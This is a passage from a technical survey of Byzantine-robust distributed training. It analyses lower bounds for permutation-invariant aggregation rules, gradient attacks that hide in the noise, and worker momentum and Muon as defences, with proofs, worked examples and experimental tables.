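The paper omits the halfway argument and uses the full distance between the minima to get the order of the error, $\mu(G/\mu)^2=\delta\sigma^2/6\mu$. The halfway argument gives the same dependence on $\delta$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the error grows without limit as $\mu$ shrinks. The two minima are $G/\mu$ apart, so they move further apart as the parabolas flatten. But for these parabolas, the squared gradient is $2\mu$ times the excess loss, so the same argument gives it a floor of $\delta\sigma^2/48$, whatever $\mu$ is.

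The lower bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Tupitsa and colleagues prove an upper bound for gradient steps with any robust aggregator, including permutation-invariant methods such as the trimmed mean. With identical data and small steps, their bound on the squared distance to the solution settles at about $24c\,\delta\sigma^2/\mu^2$. The lower bound, converted to squared distance, is $\delta\sigma^2/48\mu^2$. Both bounds depend on $\delta$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ in the same way, although their constants are far apart.

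### Three slips in the printed proof

The appendix contains three small errors that can confuse a reader who checks it line by line. All are easy to fix, and the theorem still holds.

- It states that $(1+\gamma)np\ge\delta n$. The inequality should point the other way, because the attackers need the count to stay *below* $\delta n$.
- The forged gradient appears as $\mu x-\sigma/\sqrt\delta$. It has to be $\mu x-\sigma/\sqrt p$ with $p=\delta/6$, the same value that honest workers send in the all-honest problem. Otherwise the server could tell the problems apart from a single forged message.
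- The honest gradient in the attacked problem appears once as $x$ instead of $\mu x$.

### An example with 300 workers

With $n=300$, $\delta=0.12$, $\sigma=\mu=1$ and $t=1000$ rounds, there can be up to 36 Byzantine workers. The theorem applies because its condition requires at least $4(1+\ln1000)\approx31.6$.

The rare gradient has probability $p=0.02$ and lies $1/\sqrt{0.02}\approx7.07$ below the ordinary one. On average, six workers per round send the rare gradient. The all-honest problem has its minimum at $G=\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.141$, and the attacked problem has its minimum at 0. According to the theorem, every invariant algorithm has an expected excess loss of at least $0.12/96=0.00125$ on at least one of these two problems.

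Of the rules introduced earlier, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all return the ordinary gradient when only a handful of the 300 messages are rare, so they lead to 0 in both problems. The plain average includes every rare gradient and leads to 0.141 in both. Centered clipping shortens the rare deviation to the clipping radius $\tau$, and with $\tau=3.5$ the model settles between these values, around 0.071.

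| Rule | Model it approaches | Excess loss, all-honest problem | Excess loss, attacked problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum, geometric median | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.141 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Centered clipping with $\tau=3.5$ | about 0.071 | about 0.0025 | about 0.0025 |

(These values ignore the fluctuations caused by a fixed step size. The plain average would do far worse against an attacker who did more than imitate honest noise.)

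Centered clipping reaches roughly the best possible compromise. The floor of 0.00125 is half of 0.0025 only because the proof allows for the imitation failing half the time, although with these numbers it almost never fails.

In the all-honest problem, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum can miss the optimum if the noise is skewed, as Karimireddy and colleagues prove in Theorem I. For example, the distribution with density $3/x^4$ for $x\ge1$ has mean 1.5 but median 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. Theorem II shows that no symmetric rule can solve both of the problems above.

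A server that kept records for each worker could easily tell the two problems apart. In the all-honest problem, each worker sends the rare gradient in about 20 of the 1000 rounds, and a given worker has about a one in 600 million chance of never sending it. In the attacked problem, 264 workers never send it.

### Identical data and simple attackers

In both problems, all honest workers draw from the same distribution, so $\zeta^2=0$ and heterogeneity plays no part in the failure.

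In the attacked problem there is no gradient noise either. The server fails because it cannot distinguish the rare gradients from honest noise. If honest gradients were guaranteed to be exact, the server could follow the majority and reach the minimum. The floor depends on how much noise the server must allow for, so larger batches lower the floor by reducing that noise.

The theorem does not depend on an all-seeing attacker. Definition A of the paper allows one, but the proof of Theorem II barely uses that power. The Byzantine workers receive the current model, as every worker does, compute the honest gradient from it, and subtract a fixed number when it is their turn. They can set the schedule of turns before training starts, and they do not need to see the other workers' messages or know which algorithm the server runs.

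The same construction explains why no algorithm can converge if the set of Byzantine workers may change in every round. The attackers could then choose $C_s$ workers at random in each round and make them send the rare gradient. Every worker's record would look the same as in the all-honest problem, so even a server that tracked individual workers could not tell the two problems apart.

### What a different noise distribution changes

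The rare gradient has to be large. It lies $\sigma\sqrt{6/\delta}$ below the ordinary one, a gap of about $7\sigma$ for $\delta=0.12$ and about $24\sigma$ for $\delta=0.01$. A bound on the variance allows such values if they are rare enough, but a stronger assumption about the noise may not.

Suppose that honest gradients never deviate from their mean by more than $V$. The attackers can still use the same trick with a rare gradient only $V$ below the ordinary one. The minima are then $pV/\mu$ apart, and the floor is of the order $\delta^2V^2/\mu$. In the 300-worker example with $V=1$, bounded noise makes the floor fifty times lower, from 0.00125 to 0.000025, but does not remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues make the matching observation for a single round. If no honest vector is longer than $\rho$, the server can shorten any longer message to length $\rho$ before averaging, and the attackers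 can then shift the result by only about $\delta\rho$.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, but large deviations are too unlikely for the two-valued gradient to work, so the attackers need another way to make two problems indistinguishable. The honest gradients in the two problems now follow bell curves of the same width with slightly different centres. In each problem, the attackers send values that honest workers would send more often in the *other* problem, so that the overall distribution of messages is the same in both. They control only a small fraction of the messages, so this works only if the curves nearly coincide. The centres can differ by order $\delta\sigma$, compared with $\sigma\sqrt\delta$ for the two-valued gradient. If the attackers forge an average of six messages per round in the 300-worker example, the minima are about 0.051 apart instead of 0.141.

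The table shows results from robust statistics on how the smallest achievable squared error for a single mean depends on the honest distribution, in one dimension and with unlimited samples. Lai and colleagues give lower bounds for Gaussian noise and for noise with bounded fourth moments, where the average fourth power of the deviations is at most a constant times $\sigma^4$. The rates for noise with bounded variance and for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, come from Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*. *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) derives the same sub-Gaussian term.

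| Assumption on honest noise | Order of the squared error | $\delta=0.01$, $\sigma=1$, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | $\delta\sigma^2$ | 0.01 |
| Bounded fourth moments | $\delta^{3/2}\sigma^2$ | 0.001 |
| Sub-Gaussian | $\delta^2\ln(1/\delta)\,\sigma^2$ | 0.0005 |
| Gaussian | $\delta^2\sigma^2$ | 0.0001 |

These rates matter for training because an invariant algorithm gains little from many rounds. On the parabolas above, $t$ rounds of $n$ messages amount to one unordered sample of $tn$ values, some of them forged. The bound of Lai and colleagues holds for samples of any size, so a longer run does not help. In their model each value is forged independently with a fixed probability, while in training at most $\delta n$ messages are forged in each round. The theorem includes a condition on $n$ and $t$ to handle this difference.

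Which row applies depends on the task. Karimireddy and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, describe the noise as nearly Gaussian for standard image recognition with large batches and heavy-tailed for language tasks and imbalanced datasets. With 1% Byzantine workers, the floor in the Gaussian case could be a hundred times lower than under the bounded-variance rate, ignoring constants.

### Every algorithm has a bad problem

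Theorem II rules out an invariant algorithm that does well on *both* problems, but an algorithm can still do well on one of them. For example, the median solves the attacked problem perfectly, and so does a server that outputs 0 without reading any messages. The pair depends only on $\delta$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$, so every invariant algorithm fails on at least one problem from the same pair.

A team that trains an image classifier with the median may still get a good model despite the theorem. But the team cannot prove that the error will go to zero using only the assumptions of smoothness, strong convexity, bounded variance and a Byzantine minority, because those assumptions hold for both parabolas.

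The theorem proves only that some error remains, so some descriptions of the result are too strong. According to the introduction to the 2021 paper, aggregation rules that ignore history can be made to "eventually diverge". Divergence would mean that the error grows without limit as training continues. In the 300-worker example, the median's model stays within 0.141 of the optimum in both problems.

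Tupitsa and colleagues write that invariant algorithms fail to converge to "any predefined accuracy", and *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) uses nearly the same words. This is true if it means that they cannot reach *every* accuracy we might choose. In the example, the median guarantees an excess loss of 0.01 on both problems, but no invariant algorithm can guarantee 0.001. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) makes the more careful claim that permutation-invariant algorithms "alone cannot ensure convergence".

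### How long the floor lasts

The condition $\delta n\ge4(1+\ln t)$ limits how many rounds the theorem covers. Solving it for $t$ gives

$$t\le e^{\delta n/4-1}.$$

With 36 Byzantine workers, the theorem covers about 2,980 rounds. With 25 workers and $\delta=0.2$, five workers are Byzantine and the theorem covers one round. Karimireddy and colleagues used this setup in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, training for 100 passes over the data with batches of 32 per worker, or roughly 6,250 rounds. For a run that long, the condition requires at least 39 Byzantine workers.

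For a fixed number of workers, Theorem II does not imply the claim the paper uses to introduce it, that an algorithm oblivious of the past "retains a non-zero error even after infinite time". This is an inference from the theorem's condition, not a correction published by the authors. A footnote in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* makes the related point that the bound applies when the number of Byzantine workers is logarithmic in the number of rounds.

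The printed condition is stricter than necessary. The Chernoff step above works if $\delta n\ge2.4(1+\ln t)$, which extends the range for 36 Byzantine workers from 2,980 rounds to about 1.2 million. Exact binomial probabilities extend it much further. With 300 workers and $p=0.02$, the chance that more than 36 send the rare gradient in the same round is below $10^{-17}$, so the imitation is likely to work throughout any feasible run. With 25 workers and five attackers, the chance is about 0.00014 per round, and the proof works for about 3,500 rounds.

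For any fixed number of workers, though, this imitation fails eventually. In the all-honest problem, more than $\delta n$ workers will at some point send the rare gradient in the same round, which cannot happen in the attacked problem. An invariant algorithm could wait for such a round and then move to the right minimum.

Ruan and colleagues prove a noise floor for arbitrarily long runs, but only for gradient steps with one specially built aggregation rule. A different pair of problems gives a permanent floor for *every* permutation-invariant algorithm. This construction assumes that attackers see the honest gradients before they send their own, which the usual model allows.

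Take three workers, one of them Byzantine, and the loss $\tfrac12x^2-ax$. An honest worker's gradient is $x-1$ with probability $a$ and $x$ otherwise, so the minimum is at $a$. In the *low problem*, $a=1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$. In the *high problem*, $a=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. The attacker behaves as follows:

- In the low problem he sends $x-1$, unless both honest workers have sent it. Then he sends $x$.
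- In the high problem he sends $x$, unless both honest workers have sent it. Then he sends $x-1$.

The server never receives three equal gradients. In the low problem, it receives a single $x-1$ exactly when both honest workers send $x$, which has probability $(1/\sqrt2)^2=\tfrac12$. In the high problem, it receives two copies of $x-1$ exactly when both honest workers send $x-1$, which also has probability $\tfrac12$. So in both problems, the server receives one or two copies of $x-1$ with equal probability in each round, independently of earlier rounds. An invariant algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the two problems, however many rounds it runs. The median, for example, moves toward $x=\tfrac12$ in both. On at least one of the two problems, the expected excess loss of any invariant algorithm is at least $\tfrac12(0.207)^2\approx0.021$ after any number of rounds.

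The noise here is bounded, so this also confirms that permutation-invariant algorithms cannot guarantee convergence even with bounded noise. A similar pair exists for any larger number of workers with at least one attacker, provided the two values of $a$ are close enough. The claim about infinite time is therefore correct, though it needs a different proof. This argument does not show that the permanent floor is always as high as $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$.

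Keeping a record for each worker would solve both problems. In the low problem, each honest worker sends $x-1$ in 29% of rounds in the long run, and the attacker sends it in 91%. In the high problem, each honest worker sends it in 71% of rounds and the attacker in 9%. In both problems, the median of the three workers' frequencies is the correct value of $a$.

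## Attacks spread over many rounds, and worker momentum as the remedy

The attackers in the proof of Theorem II take turns sending a rare, large gradient. Two simpler attacks, from 2019 and 2020, add a bias in the same direction every round, too small to stand out in any single round. Such *time-coupled* attacks defeated the standard aggregation rules in experiments before Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no permutation-invariant algorithm can be safe from them.

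### Two attacks that hide in the noise

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg presented the first attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). In each coordinate, the attackers compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest messages, and they all send the mean minus $z$ standard deviations. They want $z$ to be as large as possible while some honest messages still lie further out than their own. Karimireddy and colleagues give the formula as

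$$s=\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor-\delta n,\qquad z=\max\Big\{z:\ \Phi(z)<\frac{n-\delta n-s}{n-\delta n}\Big\},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The number $s$ is how many honest workers the attackers need on their side to make a majority.

With 25 workers and 5 attackers, a majority is 13, so $s=8$. The fraction is $(25-5-8)/20=0.6$, which gives $z\approx0.25$. If the honest values are normally distributed, about 8 of the 20 lie below the forged value and 12 above it. The five forged values then take places 9 to 13 in the sorted list, so the median, which is the thirteenth value, is exactly what the attackers sent. With 11 attackers, only two honest values need to lie below the forged one, $z$ rises to about 1.07, and the median moves by more than one standard deviation.

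The trimmed mean does better with 5 attackers. It drops five honest values at each end and keeps all the forged ones, which shifts the result by about $5\times0.25/15\approx0.08$ standard deviations. The plain average shifts by only 0.05. An attack designed to get past robust rules can therefore do less harm to an undefended server than to a defended one, though a cruder attack would defeat the undefended server.

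When gradients have many dimensions, the forged messages even look more trustworthy than the honest ones. An honest gradient typically lies at distance $\sigma$ from the honest mean, measured over all coordinates, while each forged message lies only $0.25\sigma$ from it. Krum prefers messages with close neighbours, so it picks a forged one, which is near the centre and has four identical copies.

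The second attack is *inner-product manipulation*, from *Fall of Empires* by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2020). The attackers send $-\varepsilon\bar g$, a small negative multiple of the honest mean $\bar g$. A small step reduces the loss only if the server's update has a positive inner product with the true gradient, and the attackers try to make this product negative.

Suppose the true gradient is 1, and 11 attackers with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each send −0.1 alongside 14 honest workers. The plain average is about $(14-1.1)/25\approx0.52$, so the model still moves downhill, at about half speed. The median depends on the noise. If the honest values have a standard deviation of 2, about four of them fall below −0.1. The forged values then take places 5 to 15 in sorted order, so the median, in place 13, is −0.1. The model moves uphill in this way in about 95% of rounds. If the standard deviation is only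 0.3, hardly any honest value falls below −0.1, and the median is a positive honest value.

### How a small bias accumulates

A bias of $0.25\sigma$ is hard to notice in one round because the average of 20 honest gradients has a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{20}\approx0.22\sigma$. Over many rounds, however, a constant bias accumulates while random errors partly cancel. In a direction where the loss is flat, $t$ rounds of random errors move the model by about $0.22\,\eta\sigma\sqrt t$, and the bias moves it by $0.25\,\eta\sigma t$. After 100 rounds, the noise has moved the model by about $2.2\,\eta\sigma$ and the bias by $25\,\eta\sigma$. After 6,250 rounds, the bias has moved it almost 90 times as far as the noise.

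Where the loss curves upward, the honest gradients grow as the model moves away from the minimum, until they cancel the bias. For the loss $\frac\mu2x^2$, the model stops where $\mu x$ equals the bias. With a bias of $0.25\sigma$, it settles $0.25\sigma/\mu$ from the minimum, at an excess loss of about $0.03\,\sigma^2/\mu$. With smaller steps, the model takes longer to reach the same point.

### The algorithm, line by line

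Karimireddy and colleagues write out worker momentum as a full algorithm. The server chooses a step size $\eta$, a momentum parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and an aggregation rule AGG. Each worker starts with $m_i=0$. Then every round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current model $x$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker $i$ draws a new mini-batch and computes its stochastic gradient $g_i(x)$.
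3. It updates its running average, $m_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,g_i(x)+\beta\,m_i$.
4. It sends $m_i$ to the server. A Byzantine worker sends any vector.
5. The server computes $\hat m=\mathrm{AGG}(m_1,\dots,m_n)$.
6. The server updates the model, $x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\hat m$.

Only line 3 differs from the basic training loop. Each worker must store one extra vector, but the messages stay the same length and the server does the same work.

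### Why averaging over time separates noise from bias

Unrolling line 3 gives

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\big(g_{i,t}+\beta g_{i,t-1}+\beta^2g_{i,t-2}+\dots\big).$$

With $\beta=0.99$, the latest gradient has a weight of 1%, and the gradient from 100 rounds earlier has a weight of 0.37%. The last 100 gradients together have 63% of the weight, which is why people describe momentum as averaging over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds.

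The noise in one round is independent of the noise in the next. Averaging therefore multiplies its variance by the sum of the squared weights, which in the long run is

$$(1-\beta)^2\big(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots\big)=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.99$ this is 1/199. A constant bias doesn't shrink, because the weights themselves add up to 1. The table shows that a worker that adds $0.25\sigma$ to every gradient stands out more as $\beta$ grows.

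| $\beta$ | Noise in an honest message | Bias of $0.25\sigma$, in standard deviations of that noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma$ | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | $0.23\sigma$ | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | $0.07\sigma$ | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | $0.02\sigma$ | 11 |

Attackers who know about the momentum will adapt. They don't have to average their own gradients, so they can look at the honest momenta and send the mean minus 0.25 times the standard deviation of those momenta. With $\beta=0.99$ that is a bias of $0.018\sigma$, fourteen times smaller than before. On the parabola the excess loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls by a factor of about 200.

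It falls to zero only if $\beta$ approaches 1 as the training run gets longer, because a fixed $\beta$ leaves a fixed amount of noise in the honest messages.

### The 300-worker example again

In the 300-worker example, the rare gradient was 7.07 below the ordinary one. The median led to $x=0$ whether the rare gradients were honest or forged, although the minimum is at 0.141 when all workers are honest.

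Suppose every worker sends momentum with $\beta=0.99$. In the all-honest problem, each worker draws the rare gradient in 2% of rounds, so its messages, measured from the ordinary gradient, average −0.141 with a spread of about 0.07. In the attacked problem, the 264 honest workers send exactly the ordinary gradient. If the 36 attackers also send momentum and share the forging equally, each uses the rare gradient in one round out of six, so its messages average $-7.07/6\approx-1.18$ with a spread of about 0.19.

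The server can now distinguish the two problems without keeping any records. In the attacked problem the median is still 0, which is correct. In the all-honest problem the median of the momenta is about −0.133, so the model approaches 0.133 and the excess loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.00003. A small error remains because the rare gradients make the distribution of the momenta slightly skewed. For the median, this error in $x$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-\beta$.

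### The convergence rate

Theorem VI of the 2021 paper covers smooth losses, including non-convex ones, when all honest workers draw from the same data. It works with any robust aggregator whose breakdown point is at least $\delta$. Leaving out constants and terms that shrink faster, it gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2\ \lesssim\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac1T\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)} .$$

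The right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows, so there is no error floor.

Without attackers the bound is $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent with $n$ workers. Attackers add a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta/T}$, which extra workers do not reduce if the fraction $\delta$ stays the same. With 25 workers and $\delta=0.2$, the sum $1/n+\delta$ is 0.24, compared with 0.04 without attackers, so reaching the same bound takes six times as many rounds. In the 300-worker example it takes 37 times as many. These figures ignore the aggregator's constant $c$, which can make the number of rounds much higher.

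The theorem also fixes the momentum, through $1-\beta=8L\eta$, with a step size of order

$$\eta\sim\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{T(1/n+\delta)}} .$$

If $L$, $\sigma$, $c$ and the initial excess loss all equal 1, then 25 workers, $\delta=0.2$ and 6,250 rounds give $\eta\approx0.0055$ and $\beta\approx0.956$. A run a hundred times longer calls for $\beta\approx0.996$. More attackers mean smaller steps and more momentum. (A remark after the theorem prints $1/n+\delta$ in the numerator of the step size, which would mean larger steps when there are more attackers. The theorem and its proof have it in the denominator.)

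### How the proof works

Let $\alpha=1-\beta$, let $\bar m_t$ be the average of the honest momenta, and let $m_t$ be the server's estimate of that average, computed by aggregation. The proof starts each worker's running average at its first gradient instead of at zero. It then bounds the distance from $m_t$ to $\bar m_t$, which the attackers cause, and the distance from $\bar m_t$ to the true gradient.

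**The honest momenta move closer together.** All honest workers compute gradients at the same model and from the same distribution, so their true gradients cancel when we subtract one momentum from another. Only noise is left:

$$\mathbb E\|m_{i,t}-m_{j,t}\|^2\le(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\|m_{i,t-1}-m_{j,t-1}\|^2+2\alpha^2\sigma^2 .$$

Applying this inequality recursively back to the first round bounds the squared distance by $2\sigma^2(\alpha+(1-\alpha)^{t-1})$. The second term falls close to zero after a few multiples of $1/\alpha$ rounds.

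**The robust aggregator turns this into a limit on the attackers.** Its squared error is at most $c\delta$ times the squared spread of the honest messages, so

$$\mathbb E\|m_t-\bar m_t\|^2\le2c\delta\sigma^2\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\big).$$

The proof involves the attackers only in this step. The inequality holds whatever they send, so the theorem covers the two attacks above and any others that satisfy the assumptions.

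**The average momentum follows the true gradient, with a lag.** Let $\bar e_t=\bar m_t-\nabla f(x_{t-1})$ be its error. Momentum contains gradients from older models, so it is out of date whenever the model has moved. One step moves the model by $\eta\|m_{t-1}\|$ and changes the gradient by at most $L$ times that. Over the $1/\alpha$ or so rounds that momentum remembers, the change adds up to about $L\eta/\alpha$ times the size of a typical update. Setting $\alpha=8L\eta$ keeps this ratio at 1/8. The error then satisfies

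$$\mathbb E\|\bar e_t\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{2\alpha}5\Big)\mathbb E\|\bar e_{t-1}\|^2+\frac\alpha{10}\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_{t-2})\|^2+\frac\alpha{10}\mathbb E\|m_{t-1}-\bar m_{t-1}\|^2+\frac{2\alpha^2\sigma^2}n .$$

Old errors fade, the two middle terms come from the model's movement, and the last term is new noise averaged over the honest workers.

**Each step lowers the loss unless the errors are large.** Smoothness gives

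$$\mathbb E f(x_t)\le\mathbb E f(x_{t-1})-\frac\eta2\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2+\eta\,\mathbb E\|\bar e_t\|^2+\eta\,\mathbb E\|m_t-\bar m_t\|^2 .$$

Adding $5\eta/2\alpha$ times the error recursion to this inequality makes the errors of successive rounds cancel, apart from the noise. Summing over all $T$ rounds then bounds the average squared gradient by

$$\frac{4(f(x_0)-f^\star)+5c\delta\sigma^2/4L}{\eta T}+80L\eta\sigma^2\Big(\frac2n+c\delta\Big),$$

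plus terms of order $1/T$. The attackers' share of the noise, $c\delta\sigma^2$, now comes multiplied by $\eta$. In the bound of Ruan and colleagues for training without momentum, the matching term $\kappa\sigma^2$ has no such factor. With momentum, smaller steps reduce the attackers' share because they allow a longer average. The step size in the theorem balances the two parts of the bound.

The printed proof has a small gap. The 2021 definition of a robust aggregator assumes that honest messages are independent, but momenta are not, because every worker's past gradients depend on models that all the workers helped produce. The $(f,\kappa)$-condition does not assume independence, so using a rule that satisfies it with $\kappa$ proportional to $\delta$, such as the trimmed mean, closes the gap.

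The cancellation in the first step also fails if the workers hold different data, because momentum cannot average away differences between their true gradients. These differences create a separate error floor.

### Resilient averaging of momentums

Momentum was already a promising defence before anyone had a proof. As Farhadkhani and colleagues recount, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had found in a large set of experiments that worker momentum helped several rules withstand both time-coupled attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues then built a general analysis around the same algorithm, with a different measure of robustness. A rule $F$ is *$(f,\lambda)$-resilient averaging* if, for any $n$ vectors and every subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

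$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|\le\lambda\max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

Here $f$ is again the number of Byzantine workers. The error may be at most $\lambda$ times the *diameter* of the honest messages, the distance between the two that are furthest apart. The argument uses the same observation as the 2021 proof, that honest momenta converge toward one another. The diameter therefore shrinks, and so does the error the attackers can cause.

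The table gives their coefficients for 25 workers, 5 attackers and a model with many parameters.

| Rule | Proven $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.25 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.50 |
| Geometric median | 2.03 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 2.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.24 |
| Mean around the median | 4.47 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.59 |

Minimum-diameter averaging finds the set of 20 messages with the smallest diameter and averages them. It comes within a factor of two of the minimum, but there are 53,130 ways to choose 20 messages out of 25, and that number grows quickly with more workers.

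The guarantee holds for any Byzantine minority. Farhadkhani and colleagues contrast this with the 2021 result, which they say tolerates a Byzantine fraction below 1/9.7. That limit comes from centered clipping, the rule the 2021 paper recommends. Theorem VI in that paper applies to any robust aggregator, so the comparison is a fair criticism of the recommended rule but not of the paper's analysis of momentum.

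Two unusual honest messages are enough to make the diameter large. With 20 honest messages, the squared diameter can be up to 40 times their variance. The later $(f,\kappa)$-condition avoids this loss by using the variance directly.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested robust aggregation with momentum against four attacks on the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. The combination worked best, and each method alone did poorly against some attacks.

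### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 32 images per worker. They used momentum of 0, 0.9 and 0.99 with five aggregation rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, the trimmed mean, Krum and centered clipping. Besides the two time-coupled attacks, they tested *bit-flipping*, in which Byzantine workers corrupt their gradients, and *label-flipping*, in which Byzantine workers train on wrong labels.

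Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for all five rules, especially against the two time-coupled attacks. Centered clipping did best in almost every test. With momentum, it performed almost as well under both time-coupled attacks as training without attackers. The small batches made the test harder because they added noise that made the attacks harder to detect.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of attackers. The main text gives 11 for inner-product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all of them. The appendix also reports $z\approx1.06$ for "A Little Is Enough", which fits 11 attackers. With 5 attackers, the formula gives $z=0.25$, which makes the attack much weaker. Experiments were repeated as few as two times, so small differences between aggregation rules mean little.

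### Byzantine-robust Muon

The most detailed recent test comes from *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, which keeps worker momentum and robust aggregation but changes the server's last step. Muon is an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and sets all the singular values of that matrix's momentum to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

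The convergence theorem has the same structure as the 2021 theorem. The noise terms are proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, so they vanish as $\alpha$ goes to zero, but a term from the differences between workers' data remains.

In the main experiments, 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, trained ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds. Each worker held mostly images from a few classes. The server used a geometric median of bucketed momenta with $\beta=0.9$. In the *sign-flip* attack, the Byzantine workers send $-\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is now the mean of the honest momenta. In the *mimic* attack, they copy one honest worker. In the *adaptive* attack, they send the honest mean with every coordinate shifted by 0.45 standard deviations in the direction opposite to its sign. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

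| Attack | SGD | Normalized SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 49.0 | 88.0 |
| Sign-flip | 29.2 | 34.8 | 78.4 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 32.9 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| Mimic | 29.7 | 44.3 | 84.3 |
| Adaptive | 25.1 | 30.4 | 74.0 |

Muon was also ahead on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, where it reached 47.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack, compared with 35.0% for the next best optimizer. But accuracy on individual classes can be well below the average. On ResNet-18 under the same attack, Muon's accuracy on its worst class was only 25.1%.

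Most of Muon's lead over SGD has little to do with attackers, since Muon is 48 points ahead even when there are none. In a fairer comparison, Muon and a simpler method that only fixes the length of each layer's update started from the same trained model. After 200 more rounds under a sign-flip attack five times as strong, Muon reached 85.0% and the simpler method 82.4%. Under an adaptive attack thirty times as strong, the figures were 83.7% and 82.3%.

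The same study varied the momentum, and the results are awkward for the simple story that more momentum means more protection:

| Optimizer and attack | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.7$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, none | 47.1 | 50.6 | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| SGD, inner-product manipulation | 43.7 | 42.5 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| SGD, adaptive | 40.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 | 15.1 |
| Muon, none | 75.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 78.3 |
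| Muon, inner-product manipulation | 74.9 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 63.9 |
| Muon, adaptive | 73.4 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 51.0 |

Under attack, SGD did best with no momentum at all. Muon did best with moderate momentum, but even there the adaptive attack cost it 5.5 points, compared with 2.1 points without momentum. (The runs without attackers had 25 honest workers instead of 20, so these losses are only approximate.)

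This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about long runs where workers have identical data. Here, 500 rounds were too few for heavy momentum, as the low accuracy without attackers shows. The workers also had very different data, and momentum cannot reduce the spread this causes. The attack may also matter, because it always pushes against the current honest mean. Without momentum, that mean changes direction a lot from round to round, so the pushes may partly cancel. Momentum steadies both the honest mean and the attack. Anyone who raises $\beta$ as a precaution should first check how it affects an ordinary training run.

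How useful a robust rule looks also depends on the attack. Under the sign-flip, inner-product and mimic attacks, a plain average of bucketed momenta did at least as well as the geometric median with every optimizer tested. With 5 sign-flippers among 25 workers, the average is still $0.6\,\bar g$, which has the same direction as $\bar g$, and Muon ignores the difference in length. The study's version of "A Little Is Enough" was also mild, with $z=0.1$ instead of the 0.25 that the formula gives.

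A stronger attacker reversed the result. It tried four forged messages against the geometric median in each round and used the most damaging one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with the plain average, no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. So momentum does not make averaging safe, and the geometric median reduced the damage but did not come close to preventing it.

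*Byzantine-Robust Muon* also reports results for a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on short children's stories by seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. Perplexity per byte measures how uncertain the model is about the next character, and lower is better. Under the strong version of the adaptive attack, Muon's perplexity rose from 1.88 to 1.94 and SGD's from 5.04 to 7.03. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, used no worker momentum, and its perplexity rose from 2.27 to 2.36.

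### Attacks on the clipping radius

The convergence theorem holds whatever messages the Byzantine workers send, including attacks designed against momentum. However, it requires an aggregation rule whose error shrinks along with the spread of the honest momenta, and centered clipping meets this requirement only if its radius $\tau$ shrinks too.

Suppose all honest messages equal 0 and the server clips once per round around its previous aggregate $v$. The attackers always send something far away in the same direction, which clipping shortens to $\tau$. The honest workers pull $v$ back by $(1-\delta)v$ and the attackers push it out by $\delta\tau$, so it settles at

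$$v=\frac{\delta\tau}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$, the server has a permanent error of $\tau/4$, even though the honest workers send identical vectors. Momentum cannot remove this error if $\tau$ stays fixed, so Karimireddy and colleagues shrink the radius as $\beta$ grows. Rules such as the trimmed mean need no radius.

### Workers that take part only sometimes

In federated learning, the server often uses only a few workers in each round. A worker that takes part in one round out of ten needs about 1,000 rounds to collect 100 gradients, and the oldest were computed on a very different model.

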